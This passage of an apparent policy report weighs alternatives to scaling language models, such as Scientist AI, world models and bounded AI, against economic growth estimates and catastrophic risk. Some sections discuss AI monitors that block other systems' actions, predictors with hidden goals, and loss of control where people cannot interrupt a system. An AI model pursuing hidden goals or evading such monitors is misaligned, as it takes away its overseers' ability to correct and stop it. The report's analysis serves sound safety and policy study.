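The design's economic value depends on Bengio and colleagues' untested assumption that the predictor will learn to separate truth from assertion where good measurements exist, and then do the same elsewhere. Outside mathematics and science, most text records claims that nobody has verified. If the assumption is wrong, a company that asks whether a supplier is reliable will learn only what people tend to say about suppliers, which an ordinary language model can already provide. The paper's accuracy results also apply only in the limit of unlimited data and compute, so they do not show how large a useful predictor would have to be.

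Bengio expects Scientist AI to be large. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that a system monitoring an AI agent must be "at least as smart" as the agent. He wants to demonstrate the method with open models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. A halt to all large training runs would therefore stop Scientist AI too, unless regulators exempted it.

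LawZero's main use for the system is to block harmful actions by other AI, which also assumes that someone keeps building the other AI. Its second use is to propose and weigh hypotheses for scientists, which could replace some of the work that language models do. But most customers want text, code or completed tasks, and a predictor returns probabilities. LawZero's non-technical overview therefore pairs the predictor with a generator that proposes ideas. The obvious candidate for the generator is a language model, although it might not have to be a frontier one.

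### Designs that come with proofs

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains why the mathematical proofs of safety that Aguirre hopes for are hard to obtain. Neural networks are highly non-linear statistical models of processes as chaotic as human behaviour, so researchers who want guarantees mostly avoid neural networks or make assumptions that differ greatly from how developers train the leading models. The paper examines Scientist AI, which is, to its writers' knowledge, the most complete framework of this kind.

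Bengio and colleagues' theorem concerns the kind of predictor that training is likely to produce. It groups possible predictors by their total error on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, assuming C has a limit. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly.

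The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental health chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved about 100 messages to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem rightly does not assume independence, since a predictor with a hidden goal would make its errors together. Experiments could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but could not prove that R is small.

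The argument is most convincing when training starts from random weights, because such a network is very unlikely to contain a complex plan. If LawZero started from an open language model's weights, the network would already have learned to imitate people who make plans, and R could be much higher. The theorem covers only goals that arise in the predictor itself, so judging whether such designs are safer overall requires other evidence.

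### Models that predict states of the world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. When a cup slides off a table, anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict every reflection on its surface. A model that generates the next video frame uses much of its computation on the reflections. JEPA compresses video into an abstract description that omits such details, then predicts the description of what comes next.

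If the predictor also receives a proposed action, the system can compare the likely results of several actions before it chooses one. LeCun also wants a second system that would act in the world, learn from what happens and apply what it learns to new situations. The combination would replace the language model, but it would be an agent and therefore not tool AI.

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. For now, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and has no plans to earn revenue. Its supporters hope the same method will eventually work for abstract goals, such as entering a new market, but they have not shown this.

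Other developers use the term "world model" for systems that generate images. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into an interactive scene, but the scene lasts only a few minutes and an AI agent can do little in it beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its successor, GPT-3, had more than 100 times as many parameters. World models would need far more data to make a similar advance, and the best data for them, first-person video of ordinary tasks, is scarcer than text. Some companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. World models would therefore need their own period of scaling, including a large increase in compute.

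It is also uncertain whether language models lack a world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found a representation of the board in its internal activity, which the model used to play. In a later study, a network gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets. Language models seem able to learn some of the structure of the world from text, but correct answers don't guarantee that they have.

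David Silver, who led research on reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026, wants to build AI that learns without any human examples. He has raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product. His precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time. AlphaZero is only weak evidence that the method would work across the economy, because work such as managing a hospital lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of chess.

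### Networks joined to explicit rules

In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the resulting program's reasoning, but it lacked expertise that the doctors could not put into words. Neurosymbolic systems are designed to combine the strengths of rules and neural networks. A language model generates ideas, and a symbolic program stores concepts and the relations between them in a form that it can inspect, combine and extend after training.

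Yuan Cao, who founded Unreasonable Labs to build such a system, compares a language model to a very dense net. He argues that more data makes the holes smaller, but that a model with fixed weights can never produce an idea that falls through them. His company says its platform designed a strong, flexible and light sheet for 3D printing, with layered scales like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had been publishing work on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part contributed anything.

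Mathematics provides better evidence for combining neural networks with rules. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2026 that include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The language model supplies ideas, which the checker tests against the rules. But these systems depend on the model's ability, so their success is an argument for scaling. During a freeze, engineers could connect existing models to better checkers, which would support premise 1 as the improved harnesses did.

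### Bounded AI

The 2025 proposal for "bounded AI" limits what a system can do and leaves open how engineers build it. Its proponents worry most about unbounded optimisation, in which a system keeps finding more effective ways to reach a goal and people can no longer interrupt it. They would give each system only the abilities its domain requires. A model for drug research, for example, needs chemistry and biology but not the knowledge of politics and society that would help it manipulate people. Before deploying a system, developers would have to show that its effects would stay within acceptable limits, both inside and outside its domain, and that people could stop it in time if something went wrong.

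The argument depends on a conjecture that some combinations of abilities would deliver the main benefits of superintelligence without being sufficient to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold is the proponents' best example. They also pointed out that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. This shows that a system can have some abilities without others, but nobody chose that gap, and developers would need to create such gaps deliberately and maintain them.

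The proponents concede that useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in medical research, safety-critical software and other valuable fields. They also exclude dangerous fields that people understand poorly, such as automated research on AI safety. The remaining systems resemble the collection of narrow systems in the previous section and have the same difficulty with small, varied office tasks. A bounded system may also contain a language model. The proposal is therefore more useful as a rule for deploying AI than as a way to replace the output that scaling would have provided.

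### Had scaling hit a wall?

Much of the interest in these alternatives came from the belief that language models would soon stop improving. In April 2025, AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* summarised a report in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, doubted that ever larger models would lead to AGI. The models made errors with great confidence and failed on reworded versions of simple problems, which suggested that they were recalling answers instead of reasoning. Good training text was also finite, and the energy needed was becoming too expensive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that was giving way to a new age of research.

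The results of 2026 count heavily against the claim about memorisation. Genewein and colleagues' list includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. The list also includes the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel that AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for. However, some of these results are only candidates, and several come from the companies that built the models. The list is also concentrated in mathematics and software, where programs can check the answers, so it is weaker evidence about work that only a person can judge.

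The physical limits also seem further away than RAND's report suggested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030 given the limits on power, chips, data and the minimum time each training step takes. It is less certain that anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost.

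Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, so they do not show that larger pre-training runs alone would have achieved as much. Language models could also improve for years without contradicting LeCun's claim that scaling them would not be enough for human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues expect fast progress to be possible, but they also allow that current methods may reach their limits by 2030.

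Advocates of a slowdown should be careful about claiming that scaling no longer improves models much. If that were true, a halt would do very little economic damage, but there would also be very little reason for it, because further scaling would not produce the dangerous models it is meant to prevent.

### Would money and researchers move?

Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, give three reasons to expect the current paradigm to stay dominant. Companies have already invested in chips, data centres and staff that suit it, and another paradigm could not use these as efficiently. As long as the current paradigm keeps producing results, investors have little incentive to fund riskier, slower alternatives. Shah and colleagues also know of no alternative that is close to competitive. They acknowledge that the rising cost of frontier training makes cheaper methods more attractive,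 but they expect most of the money to stay with the current paradigm.

Google profits from the current paradigm, but the investment figures support the argument. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Odyssey and World Labs (another world-model company) have together raised a little over $3.3 billion. That is a lot for companies with few products, but about 1 percent of what a single training run could cost by 2030.

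The argument proves less about LeCun's and Silver's work than it seems to. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as large-scale computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms, which easily includes world models and reinforcement learning. Their examples of a real alternative are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human brains. Someone could accept all their claims and still expect a world model to overtake the language model, provided that developers scaled it.

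Their second reason also assumes that nobody restricts scaling. A cap would make further investment in larger language models less rewarding, and some of the money and researchers would probably move to other methods. The present lack of competitors is partly a result of incentives that a slowdown would change, which helps the case for substitution but does not show that the other methods would work.

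According to AEI, RAND's report recommended that the United States supplement language models with alternatives, such as brain-inspired computing and neural networks with physical laws built into them, to compete with China in the race to AGI. This is an argument for funding more kinds of research, not for slowing work on language models. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND report (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), argues that small systems will probably dominate if new algorithms cannot turn additional data into better performance. If they can, ever larger models will remain important in the near term. The results of 2026 fit the second case better.

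Frontier companies are also pursuing several approaches at once. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 percent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. If a company with the largest data centres finds such an idea, the company will almost certainly scale it.

### How far each design is from the output of language models

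| Design | Relation to the language model | Compute | Tested by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Mainly monitors other AI; may start from an open model | Similar to frontier models, in Bengio's plan | Theory, with no results from a working system |
| JEPA world models | Would replace it | Likely to grow with the data | Robots that move unfamiliar objects |
| Reinforcement learning without human examples | Would replace it | Unknown outside games | Superhuman play at board games |
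| Neurosymbolic systems | Contain one | At least that of the model inside | Formal proofs; a company's own design example |
| Bounded AI | May contain one | Depends on the domain | Existing narrow systems such as AlphaFold |

There is evidence that world models can guide simple robots and that explicit rules can make a language model more reliable, but no evidence that any of these designs could match the economic output of language models within a decade. There is also no estimate of how much they would add to growth.

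Cameron's comparison with GPT-2 allows a rough guess for world models. Language models took about seven years to get from that stage to their present abilities. At the same pace, world models would reach a comparable level within the decade, around 2033. But the training compute of frontier language models grew about fivefold a year for most of that time, or roughly 16,000-fold in six years. Aguirre's cap would allow a world model as large as today's largest language models, but not much larger. To replace the gains from further scaling, world models would have to achieve more than language models do with about the same compute, and nobody has shown that they can.

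Because existing language models keep getting cheaper to run, a new kind of AI would also struggle to earn much from tasks that those models already do well. It would have better prospects in work that language models cannot do, such as handling objects in homes and warehouses. Robots that could do this might add a great deal to output, but they would not do the scientific and office work that stronger language models might have done.

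## Estimates of growth with assistants, limited agents and unrestricted agents

Nobody has estimated how much growth Scientist AI or world models would add, but economists have modelled a related choice between AI that only assists people and AI that can take over their work. Many of the proposed substitutes for scaling would be assistants, so these estimates bear directly on premise 2. The estimates vary widely, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over a decade.

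### Sytsma's two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, compares two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI never replaces a worker. In "Agent World", AI can do anyone's job at least as well as an average person, and firms can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Sytsma treats them as outer limits, not predictions, and does not recommend either.

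He starts from a standard equation for what an economy produces:

Tools: Y = K^α × (A × L_H)^(1−α)

Agents: Y = K^α × [A × (L_H + ω × L_AI)]^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. L_H is the number of human workers and L_AI the number of agents. One agent does the work of ω people, and Sytsma lets ω vary from 1 to 10. The exponent α, which he sets at 0.35, measures how much output depends on capital. If labour doubles while capital and technology stay the same, output is multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of 57 percent. Labour in Tool World can grow only with the population, at less than 1 percent a year, while firms in Agent World can add labour by buying computers.

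A second pair of equations describes research. Technology improves at a rate that depends on research effort, R:

growth rate of A = λ × R^β × A^(−φ)

Sytsma sets λ so that technology improves by 0.9 percent in 2025. He sets β at 1, which means that twice as much research effort produces twice as many ideas. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. At his value of 0.45, the same research effort improves technology only 73 percent as fast once technology has doubled. In Agent World, φ can also move by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research. (Sytsma's published equation gives A a positive exponent, which does not fit his explanation of φ, but at 0.45 both versions slow growth to a similar degree.)

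The two economies differ in what counts as research effort:

Tools: R = (1 + ψ_tool) × L_R

Agents: R = L_R + ψ_agent × L_RAI

L_R is the number of human researchers, initially half a percent of the workforce, and L_RAI is the number of agents that do research. A tool makes each human researcher more productive by a fraction ψ_tool, between 10 and 90 percent. An agent does the research of ψ_agent people, where ψ_agent ranges from 1 to 10 in Sytsma's main text and from 1 to 20 in his list of parameters.

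The number of agents depends on computing hardware. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on hardware each year, and its price falls by 15 percent a year. Each unit of hardware supports χ agents, where χ ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help multiply themselves, so χ rises as hardware gets cheaper.

χ affects the results more than any other assumption. Drawing values evenly across its range would put 90 percent of them between 0.001 and 0.01, where agents need the least hardware, while giving each order of magnitude equal weight would put only a third there. But even the highest value is cautious by one of Sytsma's benchmarks. He assumes the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so matching a brain that works office hours would take about a quarter of a unit of hardware. At the highest χ, an agent needs 100 units,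 about 400 times as much.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination of the uncertain values.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On the means, tools add 0.03 to output in 2045 and agents add 2.68. A world that chose tools would therefore keep

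0.03 / 2.68 ≈ 1%

of the gain from agents. But a few extreme simulations, in which agents multiply output by several orders of magnitude, pull the mean up. Steady growth at 5.8 percent would make the economy only 2.2 times as large as it would be without AI, well short of 3.68.

The medians describe a more typical outcome. Over twenty years, growth of 2.0 percent instead of 1.8 makes output 4 percent larger, and growth of 4.6 percent makes it 72 percent larger. Tools then keep

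0.04 / 0.72 ≈ 6%

Rounding affects the share based on medians more than the share based on means. A published difference of 0.2 percentage points could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, so the share based on medians could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The share based on means could be between 0.9 and 1.3 percent. If the model is right, an economy restricted to tools therefore gives up more than 90 percent of the gain.

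The gap widens with time because differences in growth compound. In most simulations, Agent World starts to move ahead within 10 to 15 years, though in 2 percent it ends up slightly behind because compute is scarce and the agents are inefficient. The model is therefore a stronger argument against permanently replacing agents with tools than against a short delay. Sytsma assumes that nothing goes wrong in Agent World. He finds that safety benefits worth one to three years of current output would justify staying with tools until 2045.

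### Why tools gain so little

In Sytsma's Tool World, tools can raise output only by helping researchers invent things that improve everyone else's work. The translators in Merali's first experiment finished their texts 31 percent faster with a language model, but the same time saving would add nothing to output in Tool World because translators do not do research.

This limits tools to raising growth through research, which may be a weaker channel than production. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of AI that automates work outright. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Because the review concerns replacing workers rather than assisting them, it does not show how much assistance would add, but it gives no reason to leave production out.

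Sytsma's estimate may be low even for research. A tool in the middle of his range increases research effort by 50 percent. By a rough calculation with his equations, that should raise output in 2045 by about 7 percent, but the simulations give only 3 percent. The difference may come from λ, which he sets to match productivity growth in 2025. That growth already included the effect of the AI assistance researchers had at the time.

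Suppose that tools also made workers in general more productive, by a fixed amount reached before 2045. The next table shows results for two gains, the 20 percent in Merali's paper and the 7 percent that remains after the correction to his formula. It leaves out the extra investment that higher output would bring.

| Direct gain from tools | Share of the gain kept, on means | Share kept, on medians |
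|---|---|---|
| None (Sytsma) | 1% | 6% |
| 7% | 4% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% | 34% |
| 20%, and agents' economy gains it too | 7% | 23% |

A single gain of 20 percent raises Tool World's growth from 2.0 to 2.9 percent a year, and tools then provide between a quarter and a third of the typical gain from agents. The last row probably understates how well tools compare with agents, because people who no longer work have no use for an assistant. The direct gain matters much less when comparing means, because a few simulations with explosive growth dominate them. Tools trail agents in every row, but the size of the gap depends mostly on a channel that the model leaves out.

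### Why agents gain so much

Sytsma assumes that an agent can replace a worker in every task. If an economy with 100 workers adds 9,900 agents, each as productive as a person, labour in his equation rises a hundredfold. But if a tenth of every job still needed a person, and the rest could not go ahead without that tenth, the 100 workers could support only ten times the original amount of work, however many agents firms bought. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much lower if people and AI complemented each other in this way, and he cites studies suggesting that they do with present systems.

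In *GATE* (2025), investment in AI increases the supply of compute, more compute lets AI automate more tasks, and the resulting growth funds further investment. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people in all tasks, although many tasks would need a robot. With its default settings, the model immediately devotes 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls such results unrealistic and advises readers to treat the model as a description of how its parts interact, not as a precise forecast.

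Sytsma also assumes that agents work reliably for human ends and that the move to an agent economy causes no unemployment crisis, political backlash or war. These simplifications are reasonable because he set out to find an upper limit. But they make the 3.68 a poor estimate of what a slowdown would cost, because the slowdown is meant to prevent the outcomes that the model excludes.

The model also doesn't include a probability that scaling will produce such agents. Sytsma sets the lower limit of ω at 1, so every agent is at least as productive as an average worker, though he grants that existing AI may fall short of this. If scaling has a 50% chance of producing agents this good by 2045, the expected loss from choosing tools is about half as large.

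### Agents between the two extremes

Many real policies would allow some agents and restrict others. Sytsma found a threshold in how his results varied with the share of research that agents do. Growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. When they made up more than nine tenths, the economy's growth rate in 2045 exceeded Tool World's by more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points, figures he gives in different parts of the report.

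He suggests that a cautious, partial use of agents might therefore capture only a fraction of the benefit. This doesn't follow for a policy of limiting agents, because agents in his model have a small share of research when compute is scarce or they need a lot of it, so the economies with few agents are also the ones with poor agents. None of the simulations represents, for example, an economy where the government allows good agents in most work but keeps them out of AI research.

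The most detailed description of such an economy is *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In its "Plan A," the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that all developers would work under the same capability ceiling. Regulators would raise the ceiling step by step until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the most gifted people while researchers worked on safety.

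In this slowdown scenario, the economy grows faster than any large economy ever has. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that real GDP rises by about 50 percent in 2032. An EA Forum summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives about 85 percent for 2032–33 and says that countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. A reader commenting on the project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year.

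The growth comes from agents and robots that replace workers. Hamamoto reports that their share of all labour, measured by its economic value, goes from about 20 percent in 2032 to 85 percent in 2035. If people do the same amount of work throughout, total labour has to rise from 1.25 times the human contribution to 6.7 times:

(1 / 0.15) / (1 / 0.80) ≈ 5.3

In Sytsma's production function, a 5.3-fold increase in labour over three years raises output by 44 percent a year if other capital stays fixed, and by 75 percent a year if it grows at the same rate as labour. The calculation is rough, because people work less as the scenario proceeds and the value of their work changes, but the results are close to the scenario's figures without assuming any superintelligence. Plan A is thus a version of Agent World that limits how intelligent the agents may be. It also limits their number through permits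 for compute and robots, but loosely enough to allow growth of 50 percent or more in a year.

Plan A is good evidence that a slowdown would sacrifice little economic growth only if the slowdown lets AI advance as far as the plan's high ceiling. Frontier training pauses in 2029 but restarts in 2030, and models keep getting stronger for about five years. The plan favours larger training runs over better algorithms, on the grounds that nobody can recall a leaked algorithm but anyone with access can switch off a data centre. World compute reaches the equivalent of 60 billion H100 chips in 2034, over 200 times the total that Hamamoto's figures imply for the start of the agreement. A fixed cap on training compute like Aguirre's would forbid much of this, and restricting the economy to tools would rule out the agents.

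The plan therefore supports delay, and if anything it counts against substitution. According to the same EA Forum summary, freezing AI at today's level would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years, which supports premise 1. But American growth stayed near its usual rate of about 3 percent while the internet spread, so on the project's own view a permanent freeze would give up nearly all the growth projected under Plan A. The project's alternative "Plan S", an indefinite halt, would allow a one-time, roughly twofold increase in the use of existing models by moving compute from training to running them.

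Few economists accept the growth figures. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that 50 percent growth in a year is realistic and thinks that even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The numbers come from the project's own economic model, and the project says it is uncertain about them and confident only that AI would transform the economy. Its figures have changed since publication. Alexander's post lists a dividend per person of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. By October, the scenario listed $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035.

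### Forecasters who expect far less

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues report a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public to predict American growth. Participants gave one forecast that reflected everything they expected, and further forecasts assuming each of three levels of AI capability in 2030.

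In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, adds that AI in the rapid scenario performs like a highly competent chief executive. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

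On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
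| Proven forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario assumes AI about as capable as the agents in Sytsma's model, and at least as capable as those in Plan A's first years. Yet the economists expect it to raise growth to only 3.5 percent. They also expect 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62 percent now, and attribute about half of that fall to AI. According to Hamamoto, the employment rate in Plan A falls to 17 percent by 2038. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that the experts in their sample disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

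The economists may be right about the obstacles they mentioned: slow adoption, an ageing population, possible infrastructure shortages and the long history of new technologies that changed growth less than people had hoped. They may also have been too cautious. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the researchers suggested participants relied too heavily on them. The median economist was also not very sure, allowing for growth of between 1 and 7 percent under the rapid scenario.

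The sample has weaknesses too. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but the researchers could not adjust for the traits that make someone willing to complete such a long survey.

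These forecasts allow another estimate of what a lasting halt would cost. Government and private forecasters expect long-run growth of about 1.7 percent. The economists in the survey expect 2.5. Suppose that the whole difference came from AI progress still to come, and that a halt removed all of it. After twenty years, output would be about 15 percent lower:

1 − (1.017 / 1.025)²⁰ ≈ 0.15

On the economists' view, the true loss is probably smaller. Halting AI at its 2026 level would leave something like the slow scenario, which still brings gains, and the best models have probably already passed the level in that scenario at programming. A loss of up to 0.8 percentage points a year is similar to the half a point in this report's opening example and far below the 2.6-point gap between the median growth rates of Sytsma's two economies.

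The loss from keeping to tools would be larger if the rapid scenario were otherwise certain to happen. Growth of 1.7 percent instead of 3.5 would leave output about 30 percent lower after twenty years. Some people who fear catastrophe would accept even that loss, whereas Plan A's growth would make any lasting halt look ruinous. The economic cost of keeping to tools therefore depends less on how capable the forgone agents would have been than on how quickly an economy could put them to work.

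### Anthropic's most extreme scenario

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* covers a shorter period. In the most extreme of its three scenarios for 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher, or about 7 percent a year if spread evenly over four years. That rate is higher than the average in Agent World and twice what the economists expect under rapid progress. Anthropic places this scenario well beyond studies in which AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

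To judge whether the extreme scenario is plausible, Anthropic compares it with research on growth after AGI, including *GATE* and the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The comparison shows that a freeze at today's models would rule out such growth, unless firms could get far more from those models than any study so far has found. But these studies cannot count as independent support for the scenario's growth estimate, because *GATE* obtains explosive growth by assuming that AI can replace people in every task. Anthropic also sells AI, although predicting such an upheaval by 2030 would probably also draw unwelcome attention to the company.

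| Projection | What AI can do | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma, tools | Helps researchers but never works alone | 2.0% a year, 2025–45 |
| Sytsma, agents | Any job, at least as well as an average worker | 4.6% (median) or 5.8% (mean) a year, 2025–45 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% a year, 2045–49 |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | The same | 5.3% a year, 2045–49 |
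| Anthropic, extreme scenario | Comparable to AGI | About 7% a year to 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Rises to the level of top human experts by 2035 | About 50% in 2032 |

### What GDP leaves out of the comparison

All these projections measure success by GDP. Philip Trammell, who also worked on the Chicago Fed survey, argues that GDP can misstate prosperity when comparing economies that follow different technological paths. This problem is greatest for the projections with the fastest growth.

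Statisticians add up different goods by weighting each one by its price. Imagine an economy that produces equal values of office work and housing. AI then makes office work a hundred times as plentiful and a hundredth of the price, while the amount of housing stays the same. Output has risen about 50-fold at the old prices, but has only doubled at the new ones, because office work is now almost free. The usual compromise, a geometric average of the two, gives a tenfold increase. All three figures describe the same increase in office work and the same amount of housing.

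Plan A describes an economy much like this one, in which mental work and manufactured goods become very cheap and land becomes more expensive. Even its dividend of $1 million a year would not buy everyone a house by the sea. Sytsma's model avoids this problem only because it has a single good, so we cannot tell from its figure of 3.68 which things people would have more of. The model also counts everything the agents produce as a benefit to people, regardless of who owns the agents.

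GDP can also hide gains from agents. If agents discovered a cure that a tool economy never found, the cure would have no price in the tool economy, so comparing output could not show what patients there were missing. GDP also barely reflects longer lives or safer cars. A world that put its effort into narrow AI might therefore have a much smaller GDP than one that filled its data centres with agents, but the difference in how well people lived could be far smaller, and people in the narrow AI world could even live better.

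## Whether the alternatives carry less catastrophic risk

Sytsma's comparison of tools with agents assumes agents always do what people want. Campaigners for a slowdown expect that they sometimes won't, and would accept a smaller economy because they think it would be safer. Premise 3, that the alternatives carry less catastrophic risk, has to be judged from incidents, companies' tests of their own models, and arguments about systems that mostly do not exist yet.

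AI could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways, and an alternative that removes one may leave the others in place. One is misuse, in which AI makes it easier for someone to do harm deliberately. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system does something that nobody asked for and that people cannot stop or reverse. Wide deployment can also cause harm that builds up from ordinary use by millions of people and firms, even without misuse or a malfunctioning system. Keep The Future Human lists machines that impersonate people in public debate, the loss of jobs, and content tailored to hold one person's attention. Most of these harms fall far short of mass death, but a society that handed most of its decisions to AI could gradually lose control even if no single system seized it.

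### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without people), generality (the range of tasks it can do or adapt to), and intelligence (how well it does them). He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, and that a machine that matched the best people in all three could replace people wholesale. He considers the least risky systems to be those with only one of the properties, such as a program that bids in auctions, a small language model, or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He thinks systems with two need "major efforts to manage", and he would forbid systems with all three.

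Each missing property gives people a way to stay in control. A system without autonomy needs someone to act on its answer. One without generality cannot deal with events outside its domain, including an engineer's attempt to switch it off. People can outwit a system that isn't very intelligent. The next table shows roughly where Aguirre's scheme would place four systems, not all of which he has rated himself.

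| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Place in Aguirre's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model such as AlphaFold | Low | Low | Very high in its domain | Least risky |
| Question-answerer without goals | Low | High | High | Allowed, with careful management |
| Coding agents of 2026 | High | Fairly high | High, especially in software | Close to the forbidden combination |
| General learner that is not a language model | High | High | High, if it works | Forbidden |

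Coding agents have moved up this scale since March 2025, when Aguirre thought autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. By July 2026, some agents in OpenAI's tests worked on a single task for days.

The last row is a problem for advocates of substitution because the designs that could replace language models most fully, such as LeCun's and Silver's, are meant to act autonomously, learn almost any task and perform it well. Aguirre's scheme rates a system by what it can do, regardless of how developers built it, so it supports a limit on capability much more than a change of paradigm.

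The scheme also explains loss of control better than it explains misuse. A poisoner who uses a program to rank molecules supplies the autonomy and general competence himself, so the program only has to be good at chemistry. Aguirre compares such tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He also warns that many of AGI's dangers would remain even if it always obeyed. Governments might fight to stop a rival from getting it first, and the few companies that owned it could absorb much of the economy. A powerful enough predictor without goals could provoke the same rivalry if governments thought it would help them design weapons.

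### The agents that left their test

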